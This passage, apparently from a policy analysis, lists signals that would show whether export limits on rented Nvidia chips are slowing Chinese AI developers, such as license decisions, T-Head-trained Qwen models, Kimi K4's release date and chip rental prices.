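| **Chinese models keep pace** | Chinese chips are replacing rented ones | Companies still get foreign chips, or better methods make up for them |

License decisions by 17 February will show whether there is a real cutoff. If BIS lets most existing rentals continue and Chinese models keep pace, that will be little evidence of how the models would do without the rentals.

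The deadline in Wu's forecast for T-Head is the end of March. A large Qwen model trained entirely on T-Head chips would be strong evidence that Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's for training, especially if Alibaba disclosed how many chips it used and for how long. If Alibaba stops mentioning the date, or says it used T-Head chips only for the last stages of training, the shortage will probably last longer than Wu suggested.

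The release date of Kimi K4 will be a useful test of the slowdown. If Moonshot keeps releasing models every six months, K4 should appear around the start of the year. A summer release would fit the insiders' warning, but only if Moonshot had lost its chips abroad and had not chosen to train a much larger model.

The price of renting Nvidia chips inside China would help distinguish these explanations. A sharp rise would suggest that companies are short of chips and can't easily replace them. If the price stays flat while models keep improving, companies are replacing the chips they lost access to with either Chinese chips or smuggled ones, and SMIC's output would help show which.
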